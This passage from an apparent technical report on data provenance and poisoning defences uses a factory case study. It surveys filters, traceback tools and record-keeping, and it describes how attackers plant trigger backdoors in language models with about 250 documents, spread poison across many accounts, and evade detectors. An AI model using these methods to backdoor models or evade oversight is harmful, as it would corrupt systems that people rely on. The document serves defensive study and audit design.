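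Their first algorithm needs some trusted data, such as readings that someone has verified by hand:

1. Set the trusted data aside and divide the rest into segments.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data, and another on the same data without the first segment.
3. Test both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model without the segment does better, flag the segment and remove it for good.
5. Repeat with the next segment, using whatever data remains.

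The second algorithm is for a factory that can't vouch for any of its data:

1. Divide the data into segments.
2. Put a random half of each segment in a training set and the other half in an evaluation set.
3. Train one model with the first segment's training half and one without it.
4. Test both models on the evaluation set, leaving out the first segment's half.
5. If the model without the segment does better, remove the segment from both sets.
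6. Repeat with the next segment.

(The printed pseudocode has a slip in step 5. Taken literally, it keeps the suspect's evaluation data and discards everyone else's, so anyone implementing the method should follow the prose.)

Both algorithms need roughly one extra model per segment. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), an earlier method, tests data points individually and trains at least one model for each. The factory would need about 40 extra models to test its sensors, and about a million to test its readings one by one.

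### Why the suspect's data must leave the evaluation too

Step 4 of the second algorithm prevents a source from influencing its own evaluation. Baracaldo and colleagues show why this matters with a small simulation. They draw 200 legitimate points, each with a value x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10, and a label y of 0 or 1:

```
P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))
```

The true boundary between the classes is therefore at x = 0, above which a label of 1 is more likely than 0. One bad source then adds 10 points at x = 10 and 20 points at x = 1, all falsely labelled 0. A logistic regression, a simple model that fits a curve of this shape, now puts the boundary at 2.84. Without the bad source, the boundary is at -0.20, which is nearly right.

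| Where they remove the bad source | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set only | 82% | 78% | Looks harmless |
| Training set and evaluation set | 82% | 93% | Flagged |

The first result is wrong because of the 20 points at x = 1. The poisoned model labels them 0, which matches their false labels, so its answers count as correct. The better model labels them 1 and loses accuracy. Without provenance, nobody could tell which evaluation points came from the source being tested.

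Baracaldo and colleagues say they split 240 points between the two sets in this example, but 200, 10 and 20 add up to 230. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

### How well the filter works

Baracaldo and colleagues used simulated devices to compare the first algorithm with Calibrated RONI, a version of RONI that first measures how much legitimate points normally change a model. Both were used to protect a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. In one test, two of 12 devices sent 200 poisoned points, which cut accuracy by about 20% without a defence. The first algorithm needed at least 120 trusted points to help, and its detection was close to perfect with 280. Calibrated RONI performed badly even with more trusted points.

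In a second test, on handwritten digits, the filter helped when it had 90 trusted points and was nearly perfect with 150. But the whole training set had only 120 points, 20 of them poisoned, so anyone with 150 trusted points could train on those alone.

They also varied the share of compromised devices, which breaks the assumption that the attacker controls only a few. These are the accuracies when each device contributed 50 points:

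| Devices compromised | Perfect detection | No defence | Provenance filter | Calibrated RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

When few devices were compromised, the filter did more harm than good, presumably because it threw out honest devices. It helped a lot when a moderate share was compromised. With half the devices compromised and 50 data points per device, it still raised accuracy by 33 percentage points. The text's claim that neither method improves accuracy once attackers hold half the devices describes a run with 100 data points per device.

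In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues added a threshold so that the filter would ignore small differences. They measured how much a segment of trusted data normally changes the model, and flagged a source only if its effect exceeded the average by more than one standard deviation. With 300 trusted points, the filter still improved accuracy when 70% of the devices were compromised. But if normal changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources, or six of the factory's 40 sensors, will exceed that threshold by chance, so the factory would probably want a higher one.

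The second algorithm, which has no trusted data, stopped helping once 25% of the data was poisoned. It is also vulnerable to collusion. In another simulation, source A added 40 false points at x = 5 and source B added 40 at x = 2.5. Removing A's points lowered accuracy from 89% to 78%, because the corrected model now disagreed with B's false labels, so A looked honest. (The stated total is again 240, although the points add up to 280.) B can similarly make an honest source look guilty. The remedy is to retest every source each time the filter catches one, which for 40 sensors could mean 1,600 rounds of training instead of 40.

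In all these tests, compromised devices send only poisoned data, which makes the filter look more effective. Technician 2's account, by contrast, supplied about a third of a million labels, of which 300 are false. The model would almost certainly get worse without those labels, so the filter would keep them all. Dividing the labels by login session would put the 300 revisions in their own segment. But the factory would have to think of using sessions beforehand, because the method requires someone to choose the provenance value along which the poison clusters.

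The factory also needs the right score for judging its model. Motor 9's 400 faults make up 0.2% of the test set, so a model that misses all of them loses at most 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy. Dahme gives the general rule that making a model fail on one class lowers accuracy by no more than that class's share of the data. He says this holds for any attack, but it assumes that accuracy on the other classes doesn't fall. The follow-up by Baracaldo and colleagues lets users pick a score that suits the model's purpose, which for the factory would be the share of faults caught on each motor.

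### Working back from a mistake

Once the model has made a visible mistake, an investigator can start from the mistake instead of from the sources. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, built a tool that begins with one misclassified input and searches for the training data responsible. It needs the model, the full training set and the wrong answer:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's last layer would change if the model had learned nothing from it.
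2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Make a copy of the model "unlearn" one cluster, by training it to give every class equal probability on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
4. Show the copy the misclassified input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent, so discard it.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no more clusters can be discarded.

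The tool looks for groups because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. In one test, the researchers poisoned an image classifier so that a yellow square triggered the wrong answer. The model's loss on that answer, which is low when the model is confident in it, was 0.09. The loss fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned a clean group and rose to 6.91 after the model unlearned the poisoned one.

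Shan and colleagues ran 1,000 such investigations for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. On average, at least 98.4% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Each investigation took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one GPU. Influence functions, an older way to estimate each example's effect, stayed below 69% on a small image dataset and hadn't finished after 15 days on a large one.

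The evaluation also included attackers who knew about the tool. Some moved the poisoned data closer to normal data, and others added harmless examples in between to blur the clusters. The summary puts the worst loss of precision and recall at under 4%, but one table shows precision falling from 99.8% to 94.1%. In that case, the evasion also reduced the attack's success rate to only 21%.

In the factory, the tool would return a list of rows, and the records would identify the people linked to them. Starting from one missed fault on motor 9, an investigator might find 240 training rows, trace them to technician 2's signature, and trace the label revisions to a six-minute session at 23:40. The tool might not find those rows, however, because only 0.03% of the factory's training data was poisoned, compared with typically 10% in the tests with triggers on images.

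Even a precise tool will flag some clean data as poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned images and the precision reported for that test, it would wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs a misclassification so that the tool traces it to an innocent supplier. They want a human to confirm the result before anyone acts on it, and they think blame can be assigned only with good provenance records. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a system that links training records to contributors' names and email addresses, and warns that people could use such links to target individuals.

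Newer work extends traceback to language models:

- *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces bad behaviour to fine-tuning examples through the model's internal representations. With 5% of 5,000 examples poisoned, its precision was nearly 100%, while methods based on gradients did poorly.
- *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, which traces malicious code suggestions to the fine-tuning examples behind them.
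- *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind an answer when a developer switches on a debug mode. The name is itself a prediction, so it carries less weight than a signed record.
- *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) deals with models that look up documents before answering. A user reports a wrong answer, and the system searches the document store for the text that caused it. The factory's prediction records would shorten this search, because they list the manual pages behind each repair note.

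The high scores may not carry over to other settings. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested several methods on a conditional backdoor, using a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. One gradient-based method scored 0.296 or 0.089, depending on how the test defined the bad behaviour, while a random ranking scored 0.105. An investigator who defines the bad behaviour wrongly could therefore do worse than by guessing.

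Traceback also needs the poisoned data, which the attacker may have deleted. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for cases where the investigator has only the model and tries to recover the trigger from it.

### Poison spread over many sources

An attacker who knows that the factory filters by source can spread false labels across more sources. If 300 false labels come from one sensor's readings, that segment may stand out. If they are spread across 40 sensors, each segment contains only seven or eight, and removing any one segment changes almost nothing. In their follow-up, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that when there are many segments, each should be tested alongside only 10 to 20 others, chosen at random, so that a small effect is less diluted and easier to measure. Seven false labels among 25,000 readings would still be very hard to detect.

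Compromising a sensor costs money, but accounts are often free, which undermines the assumption that an attacker controls only a few sources. Suppose the motor maker runs a shared collection that any plant can upload readings to, and one person registers 500 invented plants. Each account has a valid login and signs its own uploads, and none sends enough to look important. The motor maker could group accounts by registration date, network address or payment card and test each group as one segment. An attacker can vary these details, though a payment card is harder to fake than an email address.

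Inspecting the content may not reveal the poison either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 honest ones in a set of mathematics questions. The defences were three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality, and most configurations found none of the poison because the examples looked like ordinary questions and answers. However, a standard quality filter rejected every poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* (2025), an attack whose target behaviour never appears in the training data and whose texts were not designed to look natural.

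### A few hundred documents

Some poisoned models behave normally until their input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Neither the factory's trusted data nor its test set would contain the trigger, so models trained with and without the poisoned data would get the same score, and the filter couldn't detect the poison by comparing them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that such an attack needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents even as training sets grow. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text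 otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to attack any model successfully, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples taught a model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and the models still behaved normally without the trigger.

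A source can therefore be dangerous at any share of the data. Suppose a developer reviews only sources that supply more than 0.01% of a training set of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). An attacker could stay under that limit with about 15,000 documents of the average length in the study, which is 60 times as many as the attack needs. A limit on the number of unreviewed documents per source would make more sense than a percentage.

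Second, removing one source at a time can miss the attack even if the developer knows the trigger. If an attacker posts one document on each of 500 websites, a model trained without any one site still has 499 of them in its training data. Its backdoor works as well as before, so every site looks harmless. The developer would have to remove many of the sites together to see a difference, and would need some other record, such as one showing a shared owner, to know which sites belong together.

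Filtering by content at least forces an attacker to submit more poisoned documents. If a filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to submit 250,000 for 250 to get through. But *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that many filters that do well in controlled tests discard too much good data to be practical at scale.

The study has important limits. Its main attack only produces gibberish, and more complicated behaviour may take more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that normally follows, and in their smaller experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened it. Models much larger than 13 billion parameters might also behave differently. Targeted attacks in general may be weaker than their average success rates suggest. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports much poorer results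 on the hardest targets, though this matters less when the attacker can choose an easy one.

### Genuine sources that send bad data

The follow-up by Baracaldo and colleagues gives an example where nobody tampers with any device or record. A regulator places sensors around factories to learn which chemicals harm air quality. A polluting factory's manager wants the model to miss the effect of one chemical, so he releases it beside the sensor on days he expects the air to be very clean. The sensor measures the chemical correctly and signs the reading. Over time, the model learns to associate the chemical with good air quality.

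Every check succeeds here because each reading is authentic and accurate for the sensor's location. The manager misleads the model by choosing when to release the chemical. A statistical test by location might still find the problem, since the readings from his factory would make predictions worse for the other factories. The regulator would then need an inspector to determine whether the releases were deliberate or the site is unusual.

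The same test can also reject a source whose data is accurate. Suppose sensor 31 monitors the factory's only water-cooled motor, which overheats at a lower temperature than the others. If the trusted data comes entirely from air-cooled motors, the model may score better without sensor 31. The filter would then drop the sensor, and the factory would lose its only examples of how that motor fails. Before removing any source, the factory should check whether the trusted data covers the same conditions.

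Relying only on trusted suppliers does not solve the problem, because a trusted supplier may, for example, have bought the data from someone careless. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends collecting data only from trusted sources and tracking its history, but lists the reliability of those sources as a remaining difficulty.

### Which records reveal which attacks

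Dahme includes a short table of this kind for his two attacks, one that flips labels and one that also stamps a trigger on the spectrograms. Monitoring overall accuracy catches neither attack, while checking each class separately catches the flipped labels but not the trigger. He also says that digests of the spectrograms catch flipped labels, but they can't. The table below covers the factory's whole pipeline.

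| Attack | Record that reveals it | What else the factory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment sends readings in a sensor's name | Sensor's signature | A list of the 40 genuine keys |
| Someone resends old readings | Sequence number and time | The last number accepted from each sensor |
| A website's content changes after a publisher lists it (split-view poisoning) | Publisher's digest | A download program that compares digests |
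| Someone changes labels after sealing | Merkle root | A clean copy to restore |
| Someone changes labels before sealing, through an authorised account | Access events and label revisions | Someone who notices the pattern, and an inspection of the motor |
| An engineer moves faults out of the training set | Preparation record | A reviewer who reads the script |
| An engineer trains on different data | Training attestation | A record that the engineer doesn't control |
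| An engineer swaps the test set | Evaluation and preparation records | A comparison of the two roots |
| An intruder raises the alarm threshold | Deployment record | A check at every load |
| One source sends enough poison to lower the score | Source of each row, combined with a statistical test | Trusted data and a score for each motor |
| A technician enters plausible false labels at her normal pace | None | A second opinion, or an inspection of the motor |
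| An attacker spreads poison over many sources or invented accounts | None, unless the accounts share some other recorded detail | Limits on unreviewed data |
| A permitted source adds examples with a rare trigger | None until someone sees the trigger work | Traceback, and the original training data |
| Someone manipulates the surroundings of a genuine sensor | None | A second sensor nearby, or an inspector |

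## What cannot be established when records are missing

The factory could trace the 300 false labels in its September data because it had kept almost every record useful to an investigator. The table below shows what it could not have established if any one of those records had been missing and the others intact.

| Missing record | Question the factory can't answer | What it has to do instead |
|---|---|---|
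| Original digests of the labels and training set | Which rows changed after the technicians saved them? | Relabel or discard all 1,000,000 September readings instead of correcting 300 labels |
| Individual identities | Whose account entered the false labels, and what else did that account label? | Recheck all three technicians' labels instead of one technician's |
| Denied attempts | Did the intruder try other accounts first? | Reset every account and review every recent session |
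| Trusted time | Did the revisions happen at 23:40 or during technician 2's shift? | Recheck every revision between two dates that an outsider can confirm |
| Digest of the cleaning script | Did the script itself alter or drop rows? | Review the script, prepare the data again and retrain |
| Digest of the test set | Did the September model pass the approved test? | Discard the test report and test again on motors the crew has opened |
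| Link from model to prediction | Which answers came from the September model? | Recheck up to two months of predictions, and every label that any model supplied in that time |

Some of these gaps cause others. A signature covers a digest, for example, so a factory that never computed digests has no signatures on its labels either.

### Without the original digests

Suppose the storage administrator changed the 300 labels after the technicians had finished. If digests had been recorded, the training job would have stopped, and the data engineer could have found the altered rows. Without them, the job trains on the false labels, and the factory learns of the problem only when motor 9 fails. It can then inspect motor 9 and correct its labels, but it has no evidence that the administrator did not change the other motors' labels.

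If the technicians recheck a random sample of 10,000 of the million labels, they still have about a 5% chance of missing all 300 false ones. A sample of 500 from motor 9's 50,000 labels is just as reliable, but the factory would have to know that motor 9 was the target. With either sample, the technicians could only estimate the maximum number of false labels likely to remain. To find them all, they would have to repeat a month's work, so the factory will probably discard the September data.

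August and July may have to go too. If the factory has no digests for those months, it can't tell when the administrator started.

### Without the link from model to prediction

The factory makes about a million predictions a month, 50,000 of them for motor 9. If each record contains the model's digest, the factory can list the September model's predictions. Without the digest, it knows only that this model replaced the August one some time after 4 September, so it has to recheck up to two months of predictions, or about 100,000 for motor 9.

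The October training set is a bigger problem because it includes readings that a model classified as normal. The technicians' signatures identify the rows they labelled themselves. A model labelled the rest, but the factory can't tell whether it was August's or September's. If the service ran the fallback model for a week after a failed check, that week's labels may be fine, but nobody can pick them out. The factory has to drop or recheck all the model-labelled rows, both in this set and in every later training set that reused them.

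Missing records are a more serious problem when the predictions affect people. A bank that can't tell which loan decisions came from a faulty model may have to review every application from the period when the model was in use.

### Four ways to lack a record

When a record is missing, the investigator needs to know why, because the reason determines what the factory can still do.

The factory may never have made the record. If the technicians share a login, no later analysis of the label server's log will show which of them used it. Any evidence would have to come from another system, such as the door locks, that recorded who was in the building.

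A record may exist but have no protection. Many machine-learning teams use an experiment tracker to store the settings and scores of each training run. Spoczynski and colleagues write that such trackers typically provide only unauthenticated metadata. If the tracker lists the dataset as "September, approved", an engineer may have typed that by hand or changed it in October. The entry is still a useful lead, and it is stronger if the storage server's log shows that the training job opened the approved file at the right time.

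Records can also be lost when data passes between organisations. Another plant might sign the temperature readings it sells to the factory, but the factory's import program might drop the signatures. The plant may still have the signed originals, so the factory should ask for them before it discards any data.

A record may be missing because someone deleted it, either legitimately or to hide something. Each authorised deletion should leave an entry showing who deleted the record, under which rule and when. Without that entry, investigators can't distinguish a record that expired after two years from one that an intruder removed.

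Deleting a record can be part of an attack. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls a model's storage can easily delete the signature stored with the model. He therefore proposes that the service refuse to start if the signature is missing, if the checking program crashes, or if that program can't reach the keys it needs. The same attacker can then keep the service from starting, which Kliukovkin considers an acceptable tradeoff. His design also has a milder setting, which starts the model with a warning, but he describes it as a temporary aid for existing systems and says it provides no integrity guarantee.

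*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024) lists eight ways that signing can fail, and an outside auditor may be unable to tell some of them apart. For example, an auditor who can't find a signer's public key doesn't know whether the signer never created it, never published it, or put it somewhere the auditor didn't look.

The NSA and its partners treat missing metadata as a security risk in their 2025 guidance. They warn that it makes data hard to interpret and can make a model less reliable, and that malicious changes to metadata also endanger the system. They recommend checking that metadata is complete and consistent before training, and filling gaps from reference data or trusted third parties. Gaps in descriptive entries, such as a sensor's units or location, can be filled this way, but most security metadata can't be, because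 reference sources don't record events such as who logged in at a given time.

### Noticing that something is missing

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to reveal gaps in a log. If the label server numbers its access events and the log jumps from 5,111 to 5,141, 29 entries are missing. The label server should sign each number together with its entry. If the log server assigns the numbers instead, its administrator can delete 29 entries and renumber the rest.

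Sequence numbers alone can't reveal that the newest entries are missing, because a gap appears only once a later entry arrives. Heartbeats, such as the routine entry that the factory's server writes every minute, can reveal the loss. They work better if each one includes the latest sequence number. A heartbeat with the number 5,140 shows that 5,140 entries should exist, even if the log ends at 5,111.

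A heartbeat proves only that the program sending it is running. If a separate program writes the access events, an intruder can stop that program and leave the heartbeat running. A better test is to have a dummy account open a dummy file every few minutes and have another computer raise an alarm if the matching access event doesn't arrive.

Reconciliation means comparing the records of two systems that should agree. One month in the factory might produce these differences:

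| One system | Another system | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway forwarded 1,000,000 readings | The storage server holds 999,700 | Someone deleted 300 readings, or the network lost them |
| The outside IT company counted 64 technician logins | The label server logged 63 sessions | One session left no access events |
| The job scheduler started two training runs | The log has one training record | The engineer trained a second model and didn't report it |
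| The production line received 1,204 alarms | The prediction log has 1,203 | Someone forged an alarm, or the service failed to log one |

The factory should match individual entries as well as totals, because one missing entry and one duplicate leave the total unchanged. It should also expect harmless differences, such as two systems with slightly different clocks recording a login at midnight on different days.

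Reconciliation depends on different people controlling the two systems. A storage administrator who can edit both can make their records match. Reconciliation also can't reveal an event that neither system recorded.

### How common the gaps are

There appears to be no published count from 2025 or 2026 of how many models or datasets on the main public hubs carry signatures or digests. The available evidence consists of older figures, measurements of related records, and researchers' impressions.

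In 2021, Stokes and colleagues wrote that people copied training data widely but authenticated it weakly, with "rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website". In 2025, Gan and Ghodsi still wrote that existing machine-learning systems lacked any verification of authenticity. This is overstated, since NVIDIA and Kaggle sign models, but neither paper was meant to measure how common authentication is. Arif and colleagues also say that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole package, but give no figure.

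Schorlemmer and colleagues measured signatures on Hugging Face before the first full release of OpenSSF's model-signing software. Signatures on Hugging Face cover commits, which are individual saved changes to a model's files, so unsigned changes can sit between signed ones. Only 20.2% of the signatures worked, a figure that does not measure how many models had one. The share of working signatures was 50.2% on PyPI (Python packages), 68.5% on Maven (Java packages) and 100% on DockerHub (containers), the only one of the four registries with its own signing tools.

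The study of four registries also examined what persuades people to sign. Maven requires signatures and has nearly complete coverage, while signing on PyPI fell after the registry stopped emphasising it. News of attacks had no visible effect on signing. Four registries are a small sample, but the result suggests that a registry's own rules influence signing more than news of attacks does. High coverage is also easier to achieve when one company does all the publishing, as NVIDIA does for its own signed models.

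Cleaning and training scripts are software too, so newer figures for ordinary software commits are relevant here. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.59%. However, Ruoti (2026) reports that GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, adds most of the signatures there automatically. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33.27% of all commits in the projects it covers, but on only 9.65% after excluding bots and changes made through GitHub's website. An automatic signature shows that a change went through somebody's GitHub account, but not that the developer used their own key.

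For models, the largest recent measurement concerns descriptive metadata. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, took the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and used an automatic tool to compile a bill of materials for each. This is how often some of the fields had an entry:

| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
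| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

For about three in five of these models, an investigator wouldn't find the name of a dataset, let alone its digest. Nearly every model had text in its description field, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholders. The study didn't measure digests or signatures.

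The lowest figures may be due to the tool as well as to what publishers left out. Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty for every model. It's hard to believe that none of the nearly 98,000 models came with a description of its intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. The sample also leans heavily towards language models, with 82,591 models for generating text.

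Checks at deployment may also be missing by default. KServe is widely used software for running models on clusters of servers. Kliukovkin, who contributes to it, writes that a start-up program usually downloads the model from storage and passes it to the prediction service without verifying it. He infers what is usual from KServe's documentation and default settings, so the number of organisations that add their own check is unknown.

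There is even less evidence about logging. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers 85 GitHub projects that showed some concern for privacy, fairness, security or explaining a model's decisions. The projects' developers generally didn't log the measurements an auditor would need, such as fairness scores, even though these projects were probably more careful than average. Only 22 practitioners replied to the study's survey, a response rate of 0.8%. The study concerns measurements of a model's behaviour, and there seems to be no comparable survey of how often machine-learning teams log access events, refused attempts or approvals.

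### Repairing a record afterwards

If the factory hashes its September file on 30 October, it can detect any later change, but the file may already contain false labels. *TEMPLAR Wales* (2026) describes a dataset about Welsh settlements that comes with SHA-256 digests of the released files, and it limits the digests' guarantee to the frozen version 1.0.0.

An independent old copy can extend the check to earlier dates. Suppose the insurer has held a copy of the file since 5 September. If its digest matches that of the 30 October file, nobody changed the labels between those dates. If the digests differ, the factory can compare the two files row by row and investigate the 300 rows that don't match, instead of a million. The comparison won't show which version is correct, so somebody still has to inspect the motor.

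The factory also needs evidence of when the insurer received the copy, because anyone can change the date on a file. The copy must also be out of the intruder's reach. A backup that synchronises with the storage server every night is useless here because it copies the false labels too.

Public data is more likely to have outside copies, but those copies don't always last. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2026) found that over a fifth of European research repositories were dead, as were more than 40% of the interfaces that let programs collect their records. The factory should therefore keep its own copy of every bearing recording it downloads.

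Sometimes the data is intact but its source is unknown. *Dataset Collections* (2026) presents a website that can help identify the source of medical images. A user runs a small program that computes perceptual hashes of the images, then uploads the hashes for comparison with those of public datasets. The images never leave the user's computer. A match suggests where an image came from, but it can't rule out tampering, because perceptual hashes are designed to ignore small changes.

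If the cleaning script's digest is missing but the training set's Merkle root survives, the data engineer can rerun the script she believes she used, with the original readings and labels as input, and compare the output's root with the surviving one. If the roots match, that script, or one with the same effect on this data, produced the training set. If they differ, she may have the wrong script, or someone may have edited the output by hand.

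Each repaired entry should include the date of the repair and the evidence supporting it. Otherwise, a later investigator could mistake an entry reconstructed in October for one originally recorded in September.

If repair fails, the factory can go back to the last snapshot it can verify. Suppose the August training set still matches a root that the insurer received in August. The factory can put the August model back into service, then train the next model on the August data and on new readings with complete records. It loses the data on any new kinds of fault that appeared in September and October. The match can't show that the August labels were correct, so the factory should test the model on opened motors before relying on it.

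### Whether full recording costs too much

Complete records cost more money to keep as files get larger. Spoczynski and Melara argue that signing and verifying large models at every stage of their life is impractical with current CPU-based methods. Models range from under a gigabyte to more than a terabyte, and each change requires a new digest and signature.

Much depends on when the hashing happens. Kliukovkin timed the download of a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a language model with 70 billion parameters:

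| Method | Time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 2,220 seconds | None |
| Hash during the download | 2,220 seconds | Under 0.1% |
| Hash after the download | 3,407 seconds | 53.4% |

Hashing during the download added almost no time because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards added nearly 20 minutes because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. Kliukovkin was testing his own proposal on one machine with a fairly slow disk. With much faster storage, the processor could become the bottleneck, the situation Gan and Ghodsi designed their GPU system for. He also didn't measure how long it takes to check signatures.

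For the factory, computing is less expensive than the other parts of record-keeping. Technicians have to spend time giving second opinions on labels, someone has to read the alerts about refused logins, and detailed logs about employees create privacy problems. The factory can't record everything equally well, so it has to choose which records to prioritize. The NSA and its partners recommend regular risk assessments to decide which security measures come first, but they don't rank the records.

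A sensible order puts first the records that nobody can recreate later and whose absence would force the factory to throw away the most data:

| Priority | Record | Approximate cost to the factory |
|---|---|---|
| First | Digests of labels, training set, test set, scripts and models | 64 megabytes a month for a full tree over the rows, and very little for the rest |
| First | Individual logins | A hardware key for each person |
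| First | Model digest in each prediction record | 32 megabytes a month |
| Next | Refused attempts and permission changes | Someone's time to review them |
| Next | Heartbeats and outside timestamps | 43,200 heartbeats and 720 hourly timestamps in a 30-day month |
| Later | A second opinion on every label | Twice the labelling work |
| Later | Proof of every training update | Specialist software and far more computing |

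The factory can apply the same reasoning within a row. It might pay for a second opinion on every label changed from "faulty" to "normal", but only on a small sample of other labels.

Sampling is riskier for access events. If the server logged a random 1% of label changes, it would keep about three of the intruder's 300 revisions, and three late changes to motor 9 wouldn't look like a pattern. The server should log every change to data, code or permissions, and sample only routine events, such as the prediction service reading its own settings. An intruder who learns which events are sampled may try to hide among them, so the server should also keep a full count of those events for reconciliation.
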